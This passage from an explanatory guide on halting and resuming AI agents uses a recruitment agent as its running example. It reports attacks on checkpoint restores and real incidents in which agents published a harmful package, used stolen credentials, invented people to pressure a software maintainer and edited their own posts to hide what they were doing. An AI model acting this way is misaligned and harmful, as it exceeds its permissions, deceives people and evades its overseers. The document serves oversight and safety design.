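Wu and colleagues sort the dangers into five kinds, all of which can occur with an undamaged checkpoint. The agent can restore every saved item correctly and still end up in a situation that could not have occurred without the restore.

| Failure | What it could mean for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint omits part of the agent's own state | The conversation comes back, but the list of finished applicants doesn't |
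| The restored parts come from different moments | A note that someone checked the scores sits beside an older file of unchecked ones |
| The outside world has changed | An applicant has withdrawn, or an interviewer is no longer free |
| A repeated step turns out differently | The model scores no. 22 again and now rejects an applicant who has a panel |
| The checkpoint has no record of an effect | The agent books a second panel |

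The researchers turned these failures into three working attacks. They got Hermes to report malware as checked and clean, Cline to forward mail without permission, and a LangGraph agent to pay twice. They then ran 347 benchmark tasks through five systems, 1,735 runs in all, and found that such failures were common, though the pattern depended on what each system saved.

Duplicates are also common without a restore. Wang and colleagues cite a test, UndoBench, in which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated an outside effect in 53% of trials. In another test, LIMBO, adding an idempotency key to every write cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

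A shared standard for interrupting and resuming might also help. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) sets out formal, machine-checked rules for both, measures five frameworks against them and provides a fix for the component that saves checkpoints.

### Resuming the recruitment agent

Suppose the company fixes the scoring overnight and wants the agent to finish the job. By then the recruiter has cancelled the ten scheduled rejections and put no. 22 on hold.

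Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat work it has already done or rely on work that somebody has since undone. If the harness restores a checkpoint from before the agent booked the panel, the agent may book another one. If it restores one from the moment of the stop, the agent's record will include the panel booking, but it will also list ten rejections as scheduled, even though somebody has since undone them. The agent would then treat nos. 24 to 33 as finished, and those ten people would hear nothing. Either checkpoint would also bring back a conversation full of faulty scores.

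Telling the agent what has changed would help. Planarian adds a description of the restored state and its earlier outcomes to the agent's context, and RAC does something similar after a rollback. But these systems can report only the changes they have recorded, so they would miss the ones the recruiter made by hand.

For this job, the company should start a new run from the applicant records instead of restoring the old one. The recruiter would first correct the records, so that no. 22 shows the existing panel and nos. 24 to 33 show that no email has gone out. The harness should check the calendar before each booking, in case she has missed an existing one. Resuming from a checkpoint makes more sense after a short pause for maintenance, when the agent's decisions are still good, nobody has changed anything in the meantime, and the log shows every effect since the checkpoint.

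## Messages sent, payments made and other acts that cannot be recalled

A new run would help the applicants who haven't heard back yet, but not the 14 who have already received rejections based on faulty scores.

An agent's act can no longer be undone once someone outside the company's control has read, copied or acted on the result. For example, deleting a document does not remove the copy on a stranger's computer. Someone who gave up on a job because of a message and accepted a worse one may be unable to go back. The law can also make an act final before anyone acts on it, as it does with many payments.

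### Erasing, offsetting and explaining

How bad a leftover effect is depends on the best repair available.

| What the company can do | Example | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the effect | Delete a draft rejection that nobody has opened | Nothing that matters |
| Only offset it | Get a refund after paying the wrong supplier | Two entries on the account, perhaps a fee, and some days without the money |
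| Only explain or apologise | Write to an applicant who has read a mistaken rejection | The applicant had the bad news and may have acted on it |

tianpan.co uses a similar division into reversible, compensable and irreversible actions, but counts a correction email as compensation, like a refund. That is too generous for most messages. A refund returns the money, whereas a correction gives the reader new information and leaves any other damage in place. If the error was a wrong room number and the correction arrives an hour before the meeting, the difference hardly matters. For a rejection it matters a lot.

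As in the POLAR system, the blog recommends that a person classify each tool in advance so that the model doesn't have to. This is a good default, but the right class can change within minutes. The company can delete a rejection while it is still in the outbox, but can only explain it once the applicant has opened it. The register of tools should therefore also record when each action becomes irreversible.

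### Why "undo send" is a delay

The sender's mail server transfers an email to the recipient's server using a protocol called SMTP. Once the recipient's server accepts the message, that server is responsible for it, and SMTP has no command for taking it back.

Gmail's "Undo Send" delays each message for 5 to 30 seconds, depending on the user's settings, and can cancel it only during that time. Microsoft's Outlook can recall a delivered message, but only within one organisation, where the same company controls both mailboxes, so it can't remove a rejection email from an applicant's private account.

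Thirty seconds is enough for a person who notices a typo just after clicking. Someone supervising an agent usually needs longer, because one faulty rejection looks much like a correct one, and the supervisor can spot the problem only by seeing several.

### Public posts and published software

Deleting a public post removes the original. It doesn't remove screenshots, copies in search engines or the notification emails that followers have already received.

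Published software can spread faster, because other computers fetch and run it automatically. PyPI (2026), the public registry for Python software, described an attack on LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting programs to language models. PyPI quarantined the harmful version 2 hours and 32 minutes after its upload. LiteLLM gets about 1,700 installs a minute, and 40% to 50% of them fetch the latest version. At that rate, computers would have fetched roughly 100,000 to 130,000 copies of the harmful version before the quarantine.

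In 2026, the AI agent Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful package on PyPI during a security exercise in which it had to find a secret hidden on a fictional company's machine. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.

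Anthropic thinks all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. Even so, one company's scanner exposed its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's database.

The agent ran until its session timed out, while it was preparing another package. If someone had ended the session a minute after the first package was published, the agent could not have used the stolen credentials or started on the next package. But the first package would have stayed on PyPI, and outside systems would have kept fetching it. The agent had not targeted the security company and had no information about it, so its plans would not have led an operator there. Someone would still have had to get the package removed, find out who had run it and tell them to replace any exposed credentials.

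Anthropic warned the affected organisations late. It began reviewing old test runs on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. On 27 July it notified the organisations affected by this incident and two similar ones. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic has since said it notified all the affected parties.

The case also supports tianpan.co's point about leaving the classification to the model. An agent that has spent hours working towards an irrecoverable act is a poor judge of whether to go ahead. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic first reported this as a sincere mistake, but later judged the reasoning biased. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result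 on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model clearly did so only three times during the run.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a different kind of leftover in July 2026: unsanctioned actions that agents had taken against real people and organisations. AISI had run a security challenge 122 times with several models and had deliberately given them internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 such actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

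In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases it was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

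AISI discovered the activity through a security alert on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, and people had already received messages from a made-up person. The agent's accounts and files were still on GitHub, which hosted the project. The agent had also left public notes inviting other agents to reuse them, and later agents did. Ending the run that wrote those notes would not have stopped another run from finding them.

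AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left and notify the users it had dealt with, and contacted other affected parties separately. Removal protects future readers, but the maintainer can't recover the time spent on the dispute. Only AISI was in a position to tell the maintainer the most useful information, that the people applying the pressure were invented and an AI agent had written their messages.

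When someone challenged its proposed code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An operator who checks only the current version of a page may not see what people read before the edit. Records kept outside the agent's control should therefore include the text of every outgoing message.

### Payments

Under Article 80 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once their bank has received it, which may be before any money has moved. If the payer uses a separate payment initiation service, or pays through the recipient, the order becomes irrevocable when the payer consents.

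A payer can revoke a payment order for an agreed future date until the end of the business day before that date. The same deadline applies to direct debits, for which payers may also have a right to a refund. After the deadline, the payer needs the bank's agreement to revoke the order, and in some cases the recipient's too.

Suppose an agent orders a €900 transfer to the wrong supplier on Wednesday. If the order is for immediate payment, the company has no right to withdraw it, even if it stops the agent a minute later. If the agent dates the payment for Friday, the company can revoke it until the end of Thursday. Dating payments ahead works like a hold on outgoing email, except that the law guarantees the payer's right to cancel.

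Instant transfers leave even less time to cancel, because EU rules require the money to arrive within ten seconds. The company can still ask the supplier to return the €900, and its bank can pass on the request. An honest supplier will usually agree, which lets the company offset the payment, but a fraudster won't. EU law also entitles payers to a refund for unauthorised payments, but a company that gave an agent its credentials and permission to pay may struggle to show that a payment was unauthorised.

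In 2023 the European Commission proposed a Payment Services Regulation to replace most of the directive, and negotiators reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The proposal leaves the rule on irrevocability largely unchanged. Until the regulation applies, companies must follow the national laws that implement Article 80.

### Contracts made by software

An agent can also bind a company by accepting an offer. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024, shows how courts might treat an agent's promises. It is a template for national lawmakers and has no legal force until a country enacts it.

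Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid just because no person reviewed each step the software took. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the software's action counts as the action of whoever uses it for that purpose. If the recruitment agent accepts an advertising company's offer of six job adverts and the recruiter stops the agent a minute later, her company has still bought them.

As an exception, the other side can't rely on an action, but only if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the company didn't expect it. If the agent orders 6,000 adverts for one vacancy, the advertising company should probably suspect an error. If it orders six where the recruiter wanted four, the advertising company has no reason to suspect one, and the contract stands.

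If an agent is stopped after making a purchase, the company usually has to negotiate or pay to cancel it. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but businesses have no such general right. Telling the seller quickly helps, because a seller that hasn't started work loses little by agreeing to cancel.

### What a halt can still do

A company can give itself more time by holding outgoing messages for a set period. Suppose the agent sent its 14 rejections at ten-minute intervals, from 15:05 to 17:15, and the recruiter pressed stop at 17:20.

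| Length of the hold | Rejections still in the outbox at 17:20 | Rejections already delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0 | 14 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 8 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 2 |
| Until the next morning | 14 | 0 |

A hold on outgoing messages has to last longer than people need to notice a fault, and its countdown has to pause when someone presses stop. If each message has its own timer and the timers keep running, a one-hour hold only delays the last six rejections, which still go out between 17:25 and 18:15. Cordon's outbox avoids this by releasing nothing until the whole task has passed its check.

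For messages already sent, the company needs a list of recipients with each one's address, the exact text, the time and the decision behind the message. tianpan.co recommends that a stop screen show what the agent has done, what the stop interrupted, what is still in progress and what the user can undo. The screen should also show whom the company needs to contact, because a list of completed tool calls doesn't make that obvious.

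The list of recipients covers only the people the agent wrote to. An applicant may have forwarded the rejection to a recruitment agency, so the correction should ask recipients to pass it on. For published software, the registry may record how many copies were downloaded but not who has them, so a public warning may be the only way to reach everyone.

A correction cannot be recalled either, so a person should write and check it. If the recruiter puts all 14 addresses in the "To" line, every applicant will learn who else the company turned down. If she writes from an unfamiliar address, some will think the email is a scam.

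### What the company owes the 14 applicants

Each of the 14 applicants lost a fair assessment, which the company can still provide while the vacancy is open. The recruiter should therefore make no job offer until someone has read all 14 applications without looking at the scores. At 15 minutes each, this takes three and a half hours. The company doesn't owe the applicants a job or an interview, and a careful human reader might have rejected some of them too.

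Data protection law supports the same conclusion. Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, among the rules that recruitment agents can trigger. It restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, which appears to include these rejections. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the applicant has the right to have a person intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision. So either the company should not have rejected people this way, or it must give them access to a human reviewer if they ask.

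The GDPR also requires the company to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. If the company passed the faulty scores to anyone else, such as a recruitment agency, it generally has to tell them about the correction. An applicant who suffered damage because the company broke these rules can claim compensation. Article 86 of the AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems.

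Deciding when to write is harder. If the recruiter waits until the review is over, she can tell each applicant the result in one email, but a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime. If she writes at once, she raises hopes that she may have to disappoint. For example, if the review finds that 4 of the 14 deserved an interview, the other 10 will have received two rejections.

She should still write to all 14 the next morning. She doesn't yet know which four they are, and an applicant who believes the first decision was sound has no reason to contest it. The email can be short. She should explain that the company sent the rejection after an error in its automated scoring, that a person is now reading the application, that the outcome is open and that the applicant will hear by a given date. She should also include her name and number.

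The seven people with interviews are better off, though the scoring may have picked some of them wrongly. Withdrawing an invitation would make a candidate bear the consequences of the company's mistake. Interviewing a weak candidate takes about an hour, and the company can add interviews for anyone else the review identifies.

### The price of holding everything back

Holds have drawbacks, so a company would not apply them to everything. They do the least harm when nobody is waiting for the message, as with rejections sent to applicants. Suppose one rejection in 200 has an error that somebody would notice overnight, and that correcting it after delivery takes an hour of staff time. An overnight hold then saves an average of 18 seconds of work per rejection, not counting any distress to applicants. Even this small saving is worthwhile because the delay does the company almost no harm.

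The same hold would ruin other messages. An invitation to a nine o'clock interview is useless if it arrives at ten. The delay also adds up in a conversation. If the agent needs four emails to agree on a time with an applicant, a one-hour hold on each adds four hours.

Blocking irrecoverable actions outright can keep an agent from completing its task. POLAR gives every action with an external side effect a score of zero, so under its rule the recruitment agent could not send any email. Tests by Kang and colleagues give an idea of how much blocking can lower performance. Several weaker models improved on airline tasks, but the average score of Qwen3.5-27B, one of the larger models, fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. A hold should lower scores less than a refusal because the message still goes out, but these tests didn't measure holds.

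Asking a person to approve each message doesn't scale well either, since someone who has to approve hundreds a day will soon stop reading them. Reviewing a day's messages in one list before sending them works better. A recruiter who sees 24 rejections together has a fair chance of noticing that the agent has turned down every applicant with a career break, which she would probably miss if she saw them one at a time.

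The recruitment company could set its holds like this:

| Action | Hold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Booking an interview panel | None | The company can cancel it |
| Inviting an applicant to interview | 30 minutes | A late invitation is a nuisance, and so is a mistaken one |
| Rejecting an applicant | Until a recruiter releases the day's list the next morning | Waiting costs little, and the applicant can't unread the email |
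| Paying an applicant's travel costs | Dated two business days ahead | The company can revoke the order until the end of the next business day |
| Offering someone the job | A person sends it | The applicant may resign from another job because of it |

With these holds in place, the recruiter who pressed stop at 17:20 would have found all 24 rejections still waiting for her.

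## What makes a stopped state safe

Even with all the rejections on hold, the recruiter might not be sure that the remaining problems can wait until morning. Three interviewers may have a panel with candidate 23, the record for candidate 22 doesn't match the calendar, and seven interviews are based on bad scores. Whether these can wait depends on what counts as a safe state, a question engineers have long had to answer for machines and, more recently, for vehicles.

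### Safe states in machinery

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, defines a safe state as the state of the equipment "when safety is achieved" (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 1997). Safety means "freedom from unacceptable risk", and risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Related standards for process plants and electric drives use almost the same words, according to a glossary by the industrial equipment maker Schneider Electric.

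This definition doesn't require the equipment to be still. According to a note, some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the equipment. A hovering drone, for example, is safe as long as its motors run, and cutting their power to stop it would make it fall.

The definition leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, notes that the standard refers to the current values of society without explaining how to determine them. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads when he wrote, and Germans kept driving. If that shows they accept the risk, then German roads are safe by definition, and by the same reasoning so are every other country's, whatever the death toll. A company that stops an agent has a similar problem, because it is mostly accepting risks on behalf of other people, such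 as applicants. It should at least decide which risks it will accept before anyone has to stop the agent.

The standard's definition of harm is also too narrow for most agents. It covers injury and damage to health, including when these result from damage to property or the environment, but it would not normally cover a wrong rejection. For an agent, harm has to include lost money, lost opportunities and breaches of people's rights.

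IEC deliberately left the concept of "fail safe" out of the standard. According to the introduction, the concept may be useful for fairly simple systems whose ways of failing are well defined. Few agents fit that description, so nobody should assume an agent is safe just because it is off.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Another standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines. It sorts stops into three categories, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for an agent.

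| Category | What happens to the machine's power | Rough equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The stop cuts it at once | A forced kill and immediate loss of all credentials |
| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | A short period for clean-up, then the same |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | A pause, with the harness running and the credentials still valid |

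The fastest stop can be less orderly than a slower one. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a slower category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. A person standing close to the arm but off its path might be safer with the slower stop.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to a manual by the motor manufacturer JVL. The choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine, and the stop must override every other function. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the machine powered, and a powered machine can move again. For the same reason, a pause that leaves an agent's credentials valid shouldn't count as its emergency stop, even if it is useful for routine corrections.

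Some machines coast for a while after the power goes off, and Schneider Electric warns operators to keep people out of the area until the machine has come to rest. The recruitment agent's effects continue for much longer than a motor's, because its last emails go out from somebody else's server 40 minutes after the stop. Colleagues should leave the agent's scores and bookings alone until those emails have gone out.

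### Stored energy and unexpected starts

A stopped machine can injure the person repairing it if it starts again. ISO's *Safety of machinery — Prevention of unexpected start-up* (2017, confirmed in 2023) deals with this danger. According to the scope reproduced by BSI, the British standards body, the start may come from the power supply, from stored energy such as a compressed spring or a raised weight, or from an outside influence such as wind. The table of contents published by SFS, the Finnish standards body, includes headings on the return of power after a cut, isolating and locking machines, releasing or containing stored energy, and unintended start commands.

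An agent has all of these in some form. The ten scheduled rejections are like stored energy because they can still go out after the agent stops. A server that relaunches a killed harness is like a machine that starts when the power returns. A webhook can also restart the agent when an applicant writes in, and the company can't control when that happens, just as it can't control the wind.

The standard is meant to let people reach into a machine safely. That purpose also suggests that, before the recruiter corrects any records, someone should make sure the agent can't restart and the script has ended. Otherwise the script could overwrite her corrections with more bad scores, and she might not notice.

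### A car that stops in the wrong place

Vehicles are closer to agents than factory machines are, because they work among people who don't operate them. Under SAE J3016, a widely used standard for driving automation, an automated car should reach a minimal risk condition when it has a serious fault or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes this condition as a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash.

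In 2026, a driverless car stopped unexpectedly in the road in Austin, Texas, and blocked an ambulance on its way to a nearby shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car stayed in the way until emergency workers got in and steered it aside. The car had hit nobody and was unlikely to while stationary, but stopping there endangered patients waiting for an ambulance.

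Tandon and colleagues list other stops that caused trouble, including one in 2023 when about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic because none could move. Other drivers can usually go around one stranded car, but ten can close a street, so a stop that is harmless for one system may not be harmless for a fleet.

These cases show that a system can carry out its safe stop and still leave people worse off. The researchers chose them from news reports, public hearings and court records because something had gone wrong, so we can't infer from them how often stopping does harm or how many crashes it prevented.

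In vehicle safety research, Kröger and Brettin (2026) write in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition isn't necessarily safe, only the least risky state available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre carried out without any analysis of the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well. A kill switch has the same weakness if it treats an idle agent the same way as one halfway through a payment run.

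One refinement that *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* reports is useful for agents too. It judges a stopped position by how risky the position is, how often vehicles end up there, and how quickly they get out. As a rough formula:

expected harm per month ≈ stops per month × hours until someone resolves each stop × harm per hour in that state

If a company stops its agent twice a month and takes 15 hours to sort out each stop, applicants and staff have to deal with unfinished work for 30 hours a month. Cutting the recovery time to one hour reduces this to two hours, even if the agent leaves its work in the same state. A company can therefore improve its stops by having someone available to deal with them.

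### A definition for AI systems

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) defines a safe state as a "state that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". It is mainly guidance for people who design and use AI systems, whereas the machinery and vehicle standards were not written for software that sends emails.

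A stopped state can be stable without being safe. It is stable if the system's parameters and visible behaviour stay the same for a set time. The ten emails sit unchanged in the queue from 17:20 to 18:00, so that part of the system is stable, but it is unsafe because it leads to ten wrong rejections.

ISO/IEC counts uncertain states as unsafe, so the recruitment agent is not in a safe state until someone has checked whether no. 23 has a panel. This is a sensible default because software often reports an unknown outcome as "cancelled".

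A system is in an out-of-control state if it is unsafe and something, such as a communication failure, prevents it from receiving or carrying out instructions it otherwise could. An agent that keeps looping on its own machine after IT has cut the network may be in this state. Cutting the network contains the agent but may also prevent IT from sending it a gentler order, so IT should keep a separate way into the machine.

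Taken literally, though, the definition of a safe state is too strict because it excludes any state with unwanted consequences. The company already has 14 wrong rejections when the recruiter presses the button, so no stop could produce a safe state by that standard, and the definition can't help her choose between a good stop and a bad one. IEC's definition is more useful because it is based on acceptable risk, so she can still ask how much more harm may follow.

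### Five candidate definitions

For an agent, people might mean at least five things by "safe".

The simplest condition is that the model has stopped. The screen shows this, and it is the easiest condition to verify, but it is not enough to make the state safe. Even if the model stopped at 17:20, ten people would still receive wrong rejections at 18:00.

A stricter criterion is that the system is quiescent, with no work pending anywhere, but a quiescent system can still be unsafe. Suppose the recruiter and IT have cancelled the emails, ended the script and traced the booking. The wrong scores are still in the applicant records, and a colleague who hasn't heard about the fault could sort by score the next morning and offer someone the job. Sometimes the lack of pending work is itself the danger. If someone stops an agent after it has disconnected a building's old fire alarm but before it connects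 the new one, nothing is pending and the building has no alarm.

The company can't roll everything back, because it can't unsend the 14 rejections. If it undid only what it could, it would cancel seven interviews, including some that applicants deserved and may have taken a day off work to attend. If it also reset every record to "under review", the records would no longer show that 14 people had already been sent rejections. The earlier state may not have been safe either. For example, rolling back a half-installed security update reopens the hole that the update was meant to close.

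Programmers may prefer the fourth candidate, that the records are consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee safety and isn't always necessary for it. At 17:30 the agent's log and the mail service's queue both list the same ten rejections due at 18:00, but the emails are still wrong. If the interview for no. 22 is several days away, the mismatch between the calendar and the record will probably hurt nobody overnight.

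The last candidate test is whether people can leave the stopped state alone without the harm growing. It gives the right answer in each of these cases. The queued emails, the unmarked scores and the missing fire alarm fail it, while no. 22's record passes for one night.

The definition of a safe state needs a time limit. Once the recruiter has emptied the queue, marked the scores as invalid and told her colleagues to make no offers, little is likely to get worse before morning, but within a week some of the 14 candidates may accept other jobs. The definition also needs to allow for some harm, since almost any delay hurts somebody a little. It should include only harm that comes from the agent's work or from stopping it. Harm from the company's unfilled vacancy doesn't count, for example, because the vacancy existed before the agent started.

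Under the revised definition, a stopped agent has left a safe state for a given period if the risk of further harm during that period is acceptable, even if people do only the tasks they have already taken on. The recruiter's state might be safe until ten the next morning. The company still has to put right the harm already done to the 14.

### A checklist for the person who pressed stop

This definition requires a prediction, which is hard to make in a hurry. The checklist below is new and draws on the engineering rules and what the agent left behind; no standard prescribes it. The right-hand column describes the recruitment agent just after the stop at 17:20, with no holds in place.

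| Condition | How to check it | At 17:20 |
|---|---|---|
| No pending work | Look at processes, queues, timers, webhooks and sub-agents, using the register | Not met: the script, ten emails and the booking for no. 23 |
| No live authority | Try each of the agent's credentials, and confirm that nothing will restart it | Not met: its credentials still work |
| Every request's outcome known, or assigned to a person | Find a result or a name beside every request in the log | Not met: nobody is tracing no. 23 |
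| No harm growing while people decide | Ask someone who knows the work what will get worse, and by when | Not met: colleagues may still use the scores |
| A record from which someone can take over | Give it to a colleague who wasn't there | Met, if the log and register are complete |

Software can do most of the checking for the first three conditions. A person who understands the work has to check the fourth, because a list of running processes doesn't show, for example, that a colleague is about to make a job offer.

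The third condition is less strict than ISO/IEC's rule that uncertain states are unsafe. If the calendar service is down all evening, nobody can find out about no. 23, and a strict rule would keep the company from reaching a safe state because of one possible panel. An assignment is enough if it names a person and sets a deadline, and the possible harm before then is small. A possible €50,000 payment to a fraudster is too urgent for that, so someone has to call the bank at once.

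Authority is harder to remove when agents have passed permissions on to other agents. Tallam proposes calculating each agent's permissions from the whole chain that delegated work to it. An agent can do only what everyone above it in the chain may do, and only with permissions that haven't expired. If IT withdraws the first agent's right to send email, all the agents below it lose that right too. Tallam bases this claim on the design's structure and has not formally proved it. The method works only for services that check with the control layer before they act.

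### Where the conditions conflict

Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, removing the agent's authority first may leave the ten emails pending and the outcome of no. 23 unknown, unless somebody else has access.

Removing pending work can also do harm. Suppose an agent that runs a vaccine store has started a program to keep the refrigerators cold. Ending the program would satisfy the first condition but ruin the vaccines. Keeping the refrigerators cold is the kind of safe state IEC's note describes, which lasts only while something controls the equipment. The program should keep running, but under the authority of a person or another system that has accepted responsibility for it.

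An agent needs time, perhaps another minute, to write a good record of what it was doing and why. That minute is well worth allowing if the agent is merely confused about the task, but it is dangerous if an intruder controls the agent, and the record may then be false.

ISO/IEC defines the cost of control to include the side effects of controlling a system, as well as the time and other resources spent on it. These conflicts are part of that cost. When a conflict can't be avoided, the fourth condition should take priority, because the others matter mainly as ways of keeping harm from growing. For example, it is reasonable to leave a record unfinished in order to stop a fraudulent payment, or to make an exception to quiescence so that a refrigerator program can keep running.

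### Why the reason for the stop matters

Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons why an automated car might have to stop, including failed sensors, sudden ice, and passengers interfering with the vehicle. They argue that the next step depends on the reason. A car that stopped for fog can rejoin traffic when the fog clears, while one with a broken sensor may need to drive slowly to a garage or wait for a tow.

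Three kinds of reason matter most for an agent:

| Reason for the stop | Example | What people can still trust | Who should clean up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong instruction | The recruiter told the agent to require a driving licence, which the job doesn't need | The agent and its log | The agent, after a corrected instruction |
| A faulty model | The scores are unreliable | The log, and clean-up code that doesn't use the model | That code, or a person |
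| A compromise | Hidden text in a CV has given the agent new orders | Only logs and accounts that the agent couldn't change | People, with separate access |

If the agent was given a wrong instruction, the company loses little by letting it finish no. 22 and cancel its own emails, so stopping with half-made bookings and unknown outcomes would be a poor result. But if the agent has been compromised, IT has to cut it off first, and stopping in that state may be the safest option available.

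Whether a stopped state is safe depends as much on the task as on the reason for stopping. An agent that only reads disk statistics can stop safely at any point, but one that is moving a customer database to a new server may have a few points where stopping is harmless and long stretches where stopping would leave customers without service. Developers should mark the safe stopping points in advance.

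When the recruiter presses the button, she may not know what caused the twenty-four strange rejections. It could be a bad instruction, a faulty model or a malicious CV. If she can cancel the emails herself, she should assume the worst and remove the agent's authority, because that only creates some extra work for her. If only the agent can clean up, removing its authority does more harm, and she shouldn't have to weigh that up alone at 17:20. Makers of machines choose between category 0 and category 1 stops in advance, based on a risk assessment, and a company can do the same for each of its agents.

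Kröger and Brettin also doubt that people can handle such decisions well under pressure. A remote operator, possibly watching several cars, may have little to do for hours and then have to understand a complicated situation quickly from incomplete data. They think errors are likely, though experience may reduce them. A recruiter who supervises an agent alongside her other work is in much the same position.

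Restarting also depends on why the system stopped. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, a car may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. Kröger and Brettin found no guidance on what to do when the cause can't be removed. For the recruitment agent, a self-check would probably be worthless, because the harness and its connections were working properly while the scores were wrong. A person should test the scoring on applications already assessed by hand.

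### Stopping the agent at random

A company can find out whether its stop works by using it often, in a test environment with invented applicants and its own mail server and calendar. One trial could go like this:

1. Start the agent on 40 applications and choose a random moment in the run.
2. Press stop at that moment, by the method that staff would use in practice.
3. Watch the outside systems until every timer and queued job would have run. A test clock can jump ahead to 18:00.
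4. Count the effects that occur after the stop, and find out where each one came from.
5. Ask someone who has seen only the log and the register to describe the state of every applicant.

The third step matters because a test that ended at 17:50 would miss all ten emails. The count has to come from the mail server and the calendar, just as ConnectOnion's test checked for the real process, not the label on the screen. It also helps to occasionally plant a leftover, such as a scheduled email that isn't in the register, because the testers' clean results mean little if they don't find it.

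Clean results have a limit that is easy to calculate. If the stop fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 120 clean trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.5%, or one stop in 40. At that rate, a company that stops its agent twice a month would see a failure about every 20 months. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials, which is practical only if the tests run automatically.

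The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. It may not hold if the live mail service is slower than the test server or if staff use a different stop method. If a trial fails and a developer changes the stop procedure, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier trials tested different software.

Random timing can also miss short periods of danger. Suppose the agent is vulnerable for two seconds in a 40-minute run, between booking a panel and saving its identifier. A random stop has a 1 in 1,200 chance of landing in those two seconds, so 120 trials have less than a 10% chance of hitting them. Testers should therefore add stops at chosen points, such as just after a request goes out and halfway through a pair of linked changes. These added stops don't belong in the count for the 3/n rule, but they are likely to find more faults.

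### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security News Wire calls for a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they are inactive and have no access to its systems. The drill has to cover the agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what happens when they work together. A test of any single agent from the Hugging Face attack, for example, would not have included the message board they shared.

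A larger team of agents is harder to stop. If each agent fails to stop 1% of the time, independently of the others, a team of 20 will have at least one still running in about 18% of drills (1 − 0.99²⁰). Failures with a shared cause are less predictable. One broken control service might leave all 20 running.

A useful drill starts while the agents are busy, with some of them waiting for others. After the stop, testers try every credential, look for replacement agents, and post a message wherever the agents exchange work to see whether anything answers. Staff should get no warning, and the person who normally orders a stop should sometimes be away. The testers also need to note what the stop breaks. If the 20 agents were answering customers, somebody has to take over the conversations, or the stop will cause disruption, as robotaxis did when they stopped in North Beach and blocked traffic.

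Homeland Security News Wire says organisations should give agents no access to their systems until they are sure the agents will obey an order to stop. That is a good reason to run the first drills with test accounts. But drills can never make a company completely sure, so it has to decide how many failed stops it can tolerate and set the agent's access accordingly. A 2.5% failure rate may be tolerable for an agent that can only book interview rooms, but it is far too high for one that can pay suppliers.

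## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, and of which agents

A company can usually decide how reliably an agent must stop. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will set a legal minimum. The article doesn't apply to anyone yet, and it will never cover many of the agents companies use.

### What the article asks for

The duty falls mainly on the provider, the party that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software firm sells the recruitment agent to the company, the firm is the provider and the company is the deployer. A company that builds the agent for its own use is both.

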